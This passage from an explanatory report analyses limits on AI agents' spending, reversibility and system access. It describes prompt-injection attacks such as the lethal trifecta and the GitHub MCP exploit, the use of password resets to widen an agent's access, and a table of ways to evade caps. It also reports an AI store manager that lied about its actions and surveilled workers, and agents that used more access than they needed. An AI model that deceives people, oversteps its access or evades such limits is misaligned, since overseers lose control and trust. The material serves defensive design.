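The share would be a poor guide to risk even if it were exact, because deleting the only copy of the accounts counts the same as reading a file. At this rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily, and Anthropic notes that a single error can have significant consequences. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an irreversible action near the start of a job limits which corrections are possible later.

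The average also hides large differences between agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents this work. The shop's refund agent makes four calls per case, one of which is an email to a customer. Anthropic uses such an email as an example of an irreversible action, and by that standard at least 25% of the agent's calls are irreversible.

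Jobs contain many calls, so the share of jobs with an irreversible action is higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a job of 90 calls would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.992⁹⁰) of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the true figure lower.

The estimate may also be too low or too high because Claude classified the calls, one at a time. For example, a change to a file looks reversible even if the next call publishes the file.

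A small share, however, makes a cap more practical. If fewer than one call in a hundred needs approval, a reviewer has time to read each request properly.

### Reversible changes that do lasting harm

The strongest objection to basing limits on whether an action can be undone is that many reversible actions do lasting harm before anyone notices. Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the page for a cereal bar and leaves out the nut warning. An employee can restore the warning in seconds. But if a customer with a nut allergy orders the bar on Saturday and nobody checks the page until Monday, she may have eaten it by the time the warning is restored.

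A reversible action can become permanent if nobody notices the mistake in time. If the shop keeps backups for thirty days and discovers that its agent began corrupting customer records forty days ago, every remaining backup contains errors.

Many irreversible actions, on the other hand, do no harm, so whether an action can be undone is only a rough guide to whether it is harmful. The shop's agent sends 400 emails a day, and nearly all of them are correct. If a clerk had to approve each one, the clerk would soon stop reading them.

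The objection defeats a cap that requires only that the company can restore the earlier state. It has less force against one that also requires the company to do so in time, although reversibility then depends on how quickly people notice mistakes as well as on the action. Waghmare and Sufi already make an exception of this kind. They class changes to access rights as hard to recover from, even though an administrator may be able to reverse one with a click, and recommend approval for each. A rule for the shop could go further:

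> An agent may change a record without approval only if the company has saved the earlier version, an employee can restore it within one day without erasing later work, and nobody outside the company can see or rely on the change until an employee has reviewed it.

Under this rule, the agent could tidy the shop's internal notes on its own. The new cereal-bar page would need a clerk's approval. A new delivery address would too, because a courier might act on it the same afternoon.

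## Limits on money

Money is the easiest of the five units to enforce because an outside party already counts it and can refuse to move it. The shop's bank keeps its own record of every payment and checks the balance before letting one through. Nobody outside the shop does this for unsupervised minutes or deleted files. Inspectors can also quickly settle whether a payment was $62 or $620, whereas they may disagree about whether an action is reversible. But money has large gaps as a measure of harm, because some of the worst things an agent can do involve no spending.

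A bank or payment processor can enforce a shop's limit on its agent's spending only if the shop sets the limit there, since neither sees the agent's instructions. A shop with accounts at three banks also needs someone to add up the three totals. Banks don't count store credit or vouchers, which the agent can hand out without moving any money.

### Four kinds of spending limit

| What the limit covers | Example | What gets past it |
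|---|---|---|
| One transaction | No payment above $100 | Many small payments |
| A period | No more than $2,000 in any 24 hours | Slow losses, and promises to pay later |
| Total exposure | No more than $20,000 paid or promised at any time | Harm that costs the company nothing |
| The agent's computing bill | No more than $50 a day for model use and cloud services | Harm that takes little computing |

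A limit on each transaction is weak on its own, because an agent could make 500 payments of $99 under a $100 limit and move $49,500. A daily limit of $2,000 would let 20 of those payments through, for a total of $1,980, and hold the next one. The per-transaction limit is still worth keeping, because it would stop a $620 refund for a $62 kettle, which the daily limit would allow.

A daily limit doesn't prevent slow losses. An agent that wastes $2,000 every day without exceeding its limit loses $730,000 in a year. A daily limit also counts only money already spent. If a shop's agent rents a storeroom for three years at $1,500 a month, the first payment fits under the limit, but the shop is committed to paying $54,000.

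A limit on total exposure covers the agent's promises to pay later. Exposure is the most the company could lose or owe at a given moment because of what the agent has done, including unpaid bills and investments that could fall in value. It is harder to measure than spending because the bank doesn't see a contract until the first payment is due.

Refusing a payment doesn't cancel the debt. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, warns that a deal can bind a company even if the agent had no permission to make it, as long as the other side reasonably believed it did. Lawyers call this apparent authority. An agent that signs its emails "Procurement Director" therefore creates more risk than one that signs as a junior clerk, even if both have the same spending limit. Thoughtworks recommends stating in the agent's messages that its authority is limited, and pausing any negotiation above a set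 sum, such as $10,000, until a person approves it.

The cloud provider can enforce a limit on the computing bill, which is what the company pays to run the agent. This limit stops an agent stuck in a loop from running up costs all night, but it may not protect the refund account, which the agent might empty using only a few cents' worth of computing. The limit matters more for agents whose work is mostly computing, such as those that do AI research.

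### Limits in payment law

European law requires strong customer authentication, which means payment firms must check a payer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a PIN, a phone or a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets firms skip this check for online payments of up to €30 if the payer's earlier online payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments. The British version for online payments, in the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), sets the limits at £25 per payment and either £85 in total or five payments.

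The totals are slightly looser than they look because they cover only earlier payments. A customer who has spent exactly €100 online since the last check can still spend another €30. If the firm limits the number of payments instead, the literal wording allows a sixth payment after five earlier ones, for a total of €180 at €30 each. A cap on an agent's autonomy should include the payment under consideration in the total, as the rewritten refund rule does.

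The spending total resets after each identity check. This is better than a simple time limit, where telling the agent to make a button blue could restart the clock. But the check only proves who is paying, not that the customer has looked at the previous five payments, so a cap for agents should also require a review of them.

For larger payments, a firm may skip the check if it rates the payment as low-risk, the amount is below a threshold, and the firm's own fraud rate is low enough. Regulators could similarly set higher limits for companies whose agents have made few wrong payments.

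The wording is less clear about whose payments count together. In the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to the owner and each authorised person, and whether card payments and transfers count together. The same ambiguity would be expensive with agents. If a company ran ten agents, each with its own €100 allowance, the company's total limit would be €1,000.

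India's UPI Circle applies similar limits to delegated spending. It lets an account holder on UPI, the country's instant payment system, authorise someone else, such as a relative, to pay from the account. Under the limits set at its launch in 2024, a person with "full delegation" could spend up to 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees (under $200) per month without the account holder's approval. With "partial delegation", the account holder approves each payment with a PIN. An account holder could authorise up to five people, and the monthly limit applied to each separately, so together they could spend up to 75,000 rupees a month.

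### Signed mandates for agents

Payment companies are building limits of this kind for AI agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard, in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

AP2 requires the agent to present a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. If a user asks for running shoes for up to $200 and then goes to bed, the purchase works like this:

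1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain the user's conditions. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy and from which merchants. The payment mandate covers how it may pay.
2. A separate screen, run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the conditions to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint, for example. The software then signs the mandates.
3. The agent finds suitable shoes for $199 and signs two "closed" mandates for that exact purchase.
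4. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, compares the payment mandates. If the purchase breaks a condition, it refuses to release the details. The card network may check too.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the checkout mandates and can reject the order. Its payment processor checks that the payment details are valid for this purchase.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the payment conditions can include a price range, a total budget, a list of permitted payees or cards, a range of dates, and how often the agent may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do all the checking, even if a firm otherwise uses a language model to handle the order, so an agent can't talk a merchant's agent into ignoring the budget.

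A payment passes only if it and all earlier payments under the mandate add up to no more than the budget. Each budget applies to only one mandate, so a user who signs ten mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorised $10,000. The current version also doesn't cover one agent passing a mandate on to another.

Even a spending limit needs a clearly defined unit. The AP2 documentation defines the top of the price range in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. In another example, a shoe purchase, 20000 stands for $200. A credential provider that misread this as dollars would let the agent spend up to $20,000.

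Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay have a similar purpose. Both replace the card number with a substitute code, called a token, that is tied to the agent and the cardholder's permission. The network or the card's issuer can then decline a payment outside that permission.

### Trading at machine speed

Stock trading shows how fast automated losses can grow. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that send orders to exchanges or let customers send them directly. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must check that:

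- it doesn't take the customer or the broker above a preset limit on credit or capital
- its price and size are within set bounds, and it doesn't look like a duplicate
- it complies with the rules that apply before a trade, including any ban on the customer trading that security.

The broker generally has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule limits both each transaction and total exposure, and it requires the broker to refuse transactions that exceed either limit rather than report them afterwards.

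The rule already applied when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight's software was ordinary code, not an AI agent. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still had an old, unused function, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The function no longer had a working count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

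The software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, for a total of about 397 million shares. The trades averaged roughly 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of stock short, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

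Knight had set a $2 million exposure limit for the account where these trades accumulated, but no automated control enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse.

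Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute when its trading system malfunctioned in 2012, and the SEC later fined it $12 million. When losses grow that fast, even a prompt human response is expensive, so the system that sends an agent's orders has to refuse any that would exceed the agent's exposure limit. Orders that have been sent but not yet filled should count toward that limit.

### An agent with $100,000 to spend

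In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent, Luna. The company had previously put agents in charge of vending machines, including one at Anthropic's office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise of that experiment as a business with no human input.

The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the shop's lease and gave Luna a company credit card and internet access. Petersson told Business Insider that the agent got no instructions on the shop's design. According to his account in dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000, then panicked*, Andon Labs only required the agent to make a profit and spend no more than $100,000 on the layout and goods. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes an Andon Labs blog post that describes how the agent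 found painters on Yelp and sent them an inquiry.

The $100,000 limit is close to a limit on total exposure, but it left out the rent, which Andon Labs owes for three years whatever the agent does with its budget.

The agent also had less freedom than the $100,000 suggests. NBC News reports that the founders and their team set up the bank account and still approve significant purchases. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under the agent's name, Luna, gives tinned seafood and greeting cards as examples of orders that no person approved beforehand. Both accounts could be true if the agent makes small purchases alone and asks about large ones, though an agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. An enforceable version of the approval rule would replace "significant" with a dollar amount.

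Several of the agent's known mistakes would not have triggered a spending limit. Thoughtworks reports that it failed to schedule staff for opening day and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a botched form. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the agent lied about what it had done and surveilled employees.

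Andon Labs evidently judges its agents on more than money. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines with over $14,000 in total sales, says the company also watches for deception, scams against customers and inappropriate emails.

A spending limit caps how much an AI agent can waste, but it doesn't make the agent's purchases more sensible. One agent manages a café in Stockholm. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) lists some of the agent's purchases, including 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

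### What a spending limit doesn't count

The café's agent also cost people money that its accounts didn't show. It applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside and included a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* treats the officials' wasted time as a more serious problem than the odd purchases. A person who files a bad application spends an afternoon on it, but an agent could file hundreds for a few dollars in computing costs.

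Privacy breaches usually cost nothing to commit, and any lawsuits and fines come months later, too late for a spending limit to help. Breaking into another company's computers may also cost nothing if the agent finds a password left in a shared folder.

Some harmful actions even save money. An agent told to cut costs might raise the temperature of the shop's refrigerator from 4°C to 12°C. The electricity bill falls, and customers who buy the milk get sick. Or it might cancel the shop's fire insurance, which saves $300 a month but leaves the shop to pay for any fire damage. A spending limit would not prevent either action, because both reduce spending. A tight limit could encourage them, because the agent would need to find savings to finish its other work.

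Money is a good measure of harm when the harm consists of wrong payments, but a poor one otherwise. Limits on money therefore suit refunds, purchasing and trading, but an agent with a limit of $0 could still cause other kinds of harm.

### Putting a price on other harm

A company could try to close the gap by charging other kinds of harm to the same budget:

total = money spent + (price of each harmful event × number of events)

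For example, the shop might charge $20 for every customer record that its agent sends outside the company. One record would use up 1% of a $2,000 daily limit. A file of 4,000 records would cost $80,000, so the harness would hold it for approval. This resembles Sahoo's irreversibility budget, but uses dollars instead of scores from 0 to 1.

Insurers already set premiums for data breaches, and governments put a value on preventing a death when they decide which safety measures to pay for. A common unit would also let a company compare risks that it otherwise handles in separate departments.

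One objection is that the price has to be an average, while the harm varies enormously. Most leaked addresses lead to nothing worse than junk mail, but if one belongs to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, $20 is far too low. The company could charge more for sensitive records only if it knew which ones they were, and customers rarely tell a shop that they are in hiding.

Charging for leaks can also make them seem permitted. Under the $20 charge, an agent that has spent nothing all day is allowed to leak 100 records. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when day-care centres in Israel began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Companies might likewise treat leaks as something they had budgeted for. The comparison is loose, since the parents paid the fine, while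 an internal charge moves no money and does nothing for the customers.

The most practical objection to pricing is that it gives up the easy verification that made money attractive. A bank can count dollars, but it can't see that an email contained 4,000 customer records. The company has to detect the event, classify it and set the price, and it has an interest in setting a low one. An inspector would then have to audit the company's judgement instead of adding up payments.

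Prices make sense for harms that people already settle with money, such as late deliveries and cancelled bookings. A shop could charge its agent's budget $15 for each late order and check the total against the compensation it pays customers. Separate limits are better for leaks, break-ins and unsafe refrigerators. For example, the shop could ban the agent from sending the customer file to anyone outside the shop, however much budget is left.

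## Limits on which systems an agent can reach

A limit on breadth of access restricts which accounts, databases and machines an agent can get into, but not what it does there. An agent that can't open the customer file can't leak it, regardless of how much money it is allowed to spend. Credentials and network rules outside the model can enforce this limit. The hard part is counting the systems an agent can reach, because a permissions page lists what a company gave its agent, but the agent can often use that access to get into systems that nobody meant to give it.

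### Five ways to measure access

| Measure | What someone counts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The functions that the harness offers the model | One browser can do more than fifty narrow tools. |
| Credentials | The passwords, keys and tokens the agent holds | One administrator's login opens more than ten restricted ones. |
| Systems | The separate accounts, databases and machines it can enter | A folder of product photos counts the same as the payroll. |
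| Sensitivity of the data | The most private record it can read | It leaves out what the agent can change. |
| People affected | Everyone whose data, money or safety the agent could touch | A newsletter to 40,000 people outranks one patient's drug dose. |

The number of tools is the easiest measure of an agent's reach to look up and probably the least useful. Safin and Balta note that an extra tool widens an agent's reach only if it lets the agent accomplish something new, so ten tools that read the same order database give it no more reach than one. The number is also unstable. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counted over 90 tools in the official MCP server of GitHub, a code-hosting site, and reports that almost all programs that connect to such servers pick up new tools while they run, without anyone's approval.

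Data sensitivity and the number of people affected are closer measures of harm. An inspector can count the customers in a database, but someone has to judge how private each record is.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as every pair of operation and resource available to it, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reading orders and deleting orders are different pairs. A cap works better as a list of permitted pairs than as a maximum number, because a single pair could do more damage than twenty others.

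### The least access that does the job

Least privilege is the principle that a worker gets only the access the job requires. A cleaner, for example, gets keys to the offices she cleans but not to the safe. The American standards agency NIST applies the principle to computer users and to programs that act for them, according to *SkillScope* (2026).

Parkinson and colleagues describe how an ordinary agent can have far more access than its task needs. A programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. But if the programmer logged in with an older, broad type of GitHub token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the programmer can open, and 16 of those tools can write. With 30 repositories, that is up to 40 × 30 = 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, when the task needs two.

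A narrower token would solve the problem for that job. But the next job may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Programmers choose the broad token to avoid changing it several times a day. *SkillScope* makes the same point about single actions, which may be necessary for one job and excessive for the next.

Least privilege also applies at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, the values passed to it, the data that comes back, and what the agent hands on to other agents. When the shop's agent handles the cracked kettle, it could see the lookup tool, use it only for that customer's order, and get a result with the card number blanked out. If it starts a second agent to write the email, that agent needs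 no access to payments.

Sometimes a call has no single "least" permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined Google's published tables for 517 of its programming interfaces. In these tables, several permissions may each be enough for the same call, and the developer picks one. For example, one permission might let an agent read every file in an account, while another lets it read and edit only the files it created. Neither is strictly smaller than the other, so an inspector has no definite way to check compliance with a rule that demands "the minimum permission".

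### One mailbox, six systems

An agent can in effect have much more access than the company granted it. Suppose the shop lets its agent read one mailbox so that it can answer customers. Employees have used the same address to register with four online services: a courier, a supplier, a website host and a staff rota. Each service emails a password-reset link to that mailbox when somebody clicks "forgot password". The rota also sends everyone's hours to the payroll system, which uses them to calculate pay.

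The shop granted the agent access to one system, the mailbox, but the agent can reach six. The count starts with the mailbox and adds every system that something already on the list opens, repeating until the list stops growing. The first round adds the four services, and the second adds the payroll.

An agent with a browser can request a password-reset link and open it. An agent that can only send email can still forward the link to someone else. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines a message that tells an assistant to forward its user's password-reset emails to an attacker and then delete them. An agent that can neither open links nor send anything reaches only the mailbox. If logging in to the rota also requires a code from the manager's phone, the agent loses access to both the rota and the payroll, which leaves four systems.

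The second count determines the worst that can happen, since the first records only what the shop intended. An attacker who takes control of the agent can follow every link in the chain, and so can an agent that is trying to help, for example by resetting the courier's password after a failed login. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a real attack that began with text in the title of an issue that an AI agent was sorting and reached the production releases of the coding tool Cline.

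The second count is hard to keep current because it can change while the agent's permissions stay the same. If an employee registers the mailbox with a fifth service, the count rises from six to seven, and the employee may not know that the agent exists. Permissions also accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them when those features are removed. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) adds that the protocol has no way to revoke a permission or limit it to particular values.

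Software can help with part of the count. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that checks an MCP server before a company installs it and flags abilities such as running commands or writing files. The program wouldn't find the reset emails, because they depend on where employees registered an address.

Removing the links between systems is usually easier than mapping them. The shop could give the agent a new mailbox that receives only customers' messages, and forbid employees to register its address with any other service. As long as employees comply, the mailbox remains the only system the agent can reach.

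### How much access goes unused

Cloud accounts and automated scripts have far more access than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically when somebody changes code), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed.

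Neither figure includes AI agents, but both are relevant because agents mostly work through access controls that companies set up for people and ordinary software. The 1% figure may overstate the excess, because some permissions are rarely used but still necessary, such as an account's permission to restore backups, which it might use once in three years.

Agents sometimes use access they don't need. In a test cited by Parkinson and colleagues, which covered 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

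In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) estimated how much unneeded access a company could remove from its agents. The study used 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments, with each task labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Each permission counted for 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the points. Also limiting it to the permissions that a small language model predicted for each task, based on the task's description, raised that to 84.4%.

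The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is large because a department's permissions have to cover everything its staff might do in a year, while a task's permissions have to cover only that task. The experiment supports limits per task in principle, but the tighter limits also removed at least one necessary permission from 21% of the tasks, which would have interrupted them. Noyan had decided beforehand that more than 10% would be too many for a company to enforce the limits. The 84.4% also includes permissions the model removed by mistake, and its test set contained only 100 tasks.

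### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

All of these measures add up an agent's access. Some permissions are fairly harmless alone but dangerous together, so a rule can instead forbid the combination.

The best-known dangerous combination of capabilities is Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A language model reads everything, whether from its user or from a stranger's web page, as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. A stranger can exploit this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. If the agent can also read private data and send messages, those instructions can make it send the data to the stranger.

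Willison points to an attack on GitHub's own MCP server, which combined all three properties. An attacker could file an issue containing instructions in a public repository. An agent that read the issue could then use only access the user had granted to open the user's private repositories and copy what it found into a proposed code change, where the attacker could read it.

Removing any one of the three properties stops this theft. Software companies that had such flaws mostly fixed them by closing the outward channel, but data can leave in ways that are easy to miss. An agent that can only load images can still leak a password by putting it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. A user who connects one tool for private files and another for the web can also recreate the combination of all three properties without either toolmaker knowing.

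Limiting which combinations of systems an agent can reach is less convenient than filtering out malicious instructions, but it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The evidence for filters is poor, at least against a determined attacker. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

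### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other harm by widening the third property. Without supervision, an agent may have at most two of these in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. The model for this was a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. The rule lets programmers combine at most two of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

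Meta gives three hypothetical designs, each of which restricts a different property:

| Agent | What the design restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Changes and communication | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up itself. |
| Web research assistant | Private data and sensitive systems | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins. |
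| Coding agent inside a company | Untrusted input | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review what it wrongly blocks. |

The rule works well in such cases because it allows a good deal of unsupervised work. The research assistant can read any web page and fill in forms all night, and a malicious page could steal little from it. A developer can also check the design before anyone runs the agent.

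A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context, meaning the text it is working from. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then open internal systems in the same session, provided it loses its means of communication before the switch. Parkinson and colleagues propose a stricter version in which a property counts for the rest of the session, even after the access ends, because whatever the agent read is still in its context. This version would prohibit Meta's switch. Meta's version protects against theft as long as communication stays off until the session ends, but any malicious text from the web is still in the context when the agent enters the internal systems.

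Parkinson and colleagues also want access to become more expensive as an agent approaches a forbidden combination. The agent would pay for extra access from a budget, and a multiplier would raise the price:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden properties it would hold)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system always refuses the third. This is a proposal, and how well it would work is an open question.

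### Objections to rules about combinations

Two properties can be enough for serious harm. Willison, who otherwise considers the Rule of Two the best practical advice available, objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe". If an agent has no private data but can post on the shop's public page, hidden instructions in a customer's review could get it to announce that the shop has closed. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

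Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule logically sound, but an inspector now needs a list of sensitive systems, and someone at the shop has to decide whether that list includes the public page.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. An agent that reads only trusted instructions but can change the customer database has only two of the rule's properties, so the rule allows it to work unsupervised. If an employee tells it to "clear out the old accounts" and it misjudges which ones are old, it can delete thousands of active customers. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

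Many useful agents need all three properties. The shop's refund agent reads strangers' emails, looks up home addresses and moves money. Requiring a clerk to approve every action brings back the problem of approvals that nobody reads, and Meta acknowledges that some users confirm warnings blindly. The shop could instead narrow the third property so that refunds go only to the card that paid and emails only to the address on the order. A malicious email then couldn't make the agent send money or information to its sender, unless the sender placed the order. A rule would have to state whether an agent with such narrow powers still "communicates externally", since the phrase is open to interpretation.

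Bans on combinations can also block a lot of legitimate work. Noyan derived a set of these bans from the fictional company's written policy. They added no measurable benefit when the limits for each task were working. With those limits switched off, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. This may be partly because the software checked each task's whole set of permissions in advance, even though a task may need two permissions at different times. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer permissions and should apply while the agent works.

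A company could also split the properties between agents. For example, one agent could read untrusted emails and the customer file, then pass a summary to a second agent that can send messages. Each agent has only two properties, but together they can leak the customer file. The rule therefore has to treat agents that exchange data as one agent, as Parkinson and colleagues do when one agent starts another. Their method can't track data that passes to an unrelated person or company.

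### What the boundary protects

Limits on access are among the most enforceable of the five units because the system the agent is trying to use rejects forbidden requests, as when a database rejects deletions. A network rule can likewise block every web address except the courier's. Safin and Balta describe a similar arrangement, "tool fencing", in which the tool itself rejects any call outside its limits. In their example, an agent at a public body could read case records to sort incoming mail but could write only what that job required.

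Limiting which systems an agent can reach caps the damage it can do. If its login gives access to only 200 of a shop's 40,000 customer records, it can leak at most those 200, however capable or fast the model is and however many copies use the same login.

Access limits don't restrict what an agent does inside the systems it can reach. A refund agent needs access to the payment account, and with that access it can empty the account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Access limits therefore need to be combined with a limit in another unit, such as the amount of money the refund agent can pay out. They also fit badly when the work requires wide access, such as searching for faults across all the shop's systems.

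The boundary fails if somebody sets it up wrongly, and such errors are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way to give one program access to an account in another. Every server had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. That count is a poor measure of how serious the flaws are, but a company that connects its agent to such a server shouldn't assume that its authentication works.

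A faulty boundary can go unnoticed for months, because if an agent never tries to open the payroll, the log won't show that it could have. An inspector can test the boundary by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to reach the systems that should be closed, including by requesting a password reset. The shop would need to repeat the test regularly, because an employee can register the mailbox with another service at any time.

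## How limits are avoided and who can check them

The tests described so far mostly catch honest mistakes, such as an employee registering the agent's mailbox with one service too many. But some companies and users will want to stay under a limit while their agents do the same work as before. A check run from outside the company is harder to get around, but outsiders usually see less of what an agent does.

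### Four ways around a limit

A company can split work into smaller pieces, relabel it, move it to a person or product that the rule doesn't cover, or supply supervision in name only. Each of these works to some degree against all five units:

| Unit | Splitting | Relabelling | Moving it outside the rule | Supervision in name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Ten copies run for 50 minutes each under a 60-minute cap. | The company logs test runs as "idle time". | An employee runs the night's job on a personal account. | Someone clicks "continue" every 50 minutes. |
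| Class of action | A forbidden mass email goes out as 400 single emails. | Deletion becomes "archiving" to a folder that empties itself every night. | The agent writes the delete command and an employee pastes it in. | A clerk approves 300 deletions with one click. |
| Reversibility | The agent deletes a few records a day, each loss small enough to repair. | The company calls a deletion reversible because of a backup nobody has tested. | A contractor's agent publishes the page. | An employee signs off the restore tests without running them. |
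| Money | Ten orders of $190 replace one of $1,900. | A refund becomes a "goodwill voucher". | A human buyer enters the order that the agent chose. | A clerk releases all the held payments at 5 p.m. without opening them. |
| System access | Two agents get half the logins each and exchange data. | The customer file becomes "test data". | An employee exports the file and pastes it into another AI product. | A manager renews every login without reading the list. |

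Relabelling an action to avoid a rule is hardest when the rule defines the action by its effect. If "deletion" means that nobody can recover the file the next day, then moving a file to a folder that empties itself overnight counts as deletion, whatever the company calls it.

An agent that isn't allowed to delete files may write the delete command and ask an employee to run it. If she pastes it in unread, the agent has in effect deleted the files itself, but the limit has worked if she first reads the command and decides that it is right. The database log looks the same in both cases because it records only her login. A rule could count an action as the agent's whenever the agent chose it and a person only carried it out, but an inspector would need the messages between them to prove that this had happened.

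An agent may also push against a limit without being told to. Anthropic notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still act in ways nobody meant to authorise.

### How American law deals with splitting

The law deals with splitting more fully than with other ways of avoiding limits, because people have been dividing cash payments to avoid bank reports for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Treasury is considering raising that threshold because of its age, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

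eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are for the same person and they total more than $10,000, paid in or paid out, in one business day. Transactions at all its domestic branches count together. If a customer deposits $4,000 in cash on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday, the bank must report $12,000 because weekend deposits count as Monday's.

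A customer who pays in $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays under the daily total. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. § 5324) makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, or to help someone else do so. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The basic offence applies even if the money didn't come from a crime.

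The offence requires proof of intent, which makes it less useful against agents, because they may split an order without anyone intending to avoid a limit. The counting rule, which adds up the day's deposits regardless of intent, therefore has to catch most of the splitting. The ban on helping is still worth copying because it would apply to a software firm that sells a harness with a feature for dividing payments to fit under a cap.

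The duty to add up payments also depends on who knows about them. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a ruling by the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, concerns a customer who hands $7,000 in cash to one outlet of a money-transfer company and $7,000 to another on the same day. Neither outlet knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, so it must file the report. If the customer had used two unrelated companies, neither would have known the total, so neither would have had to report it.

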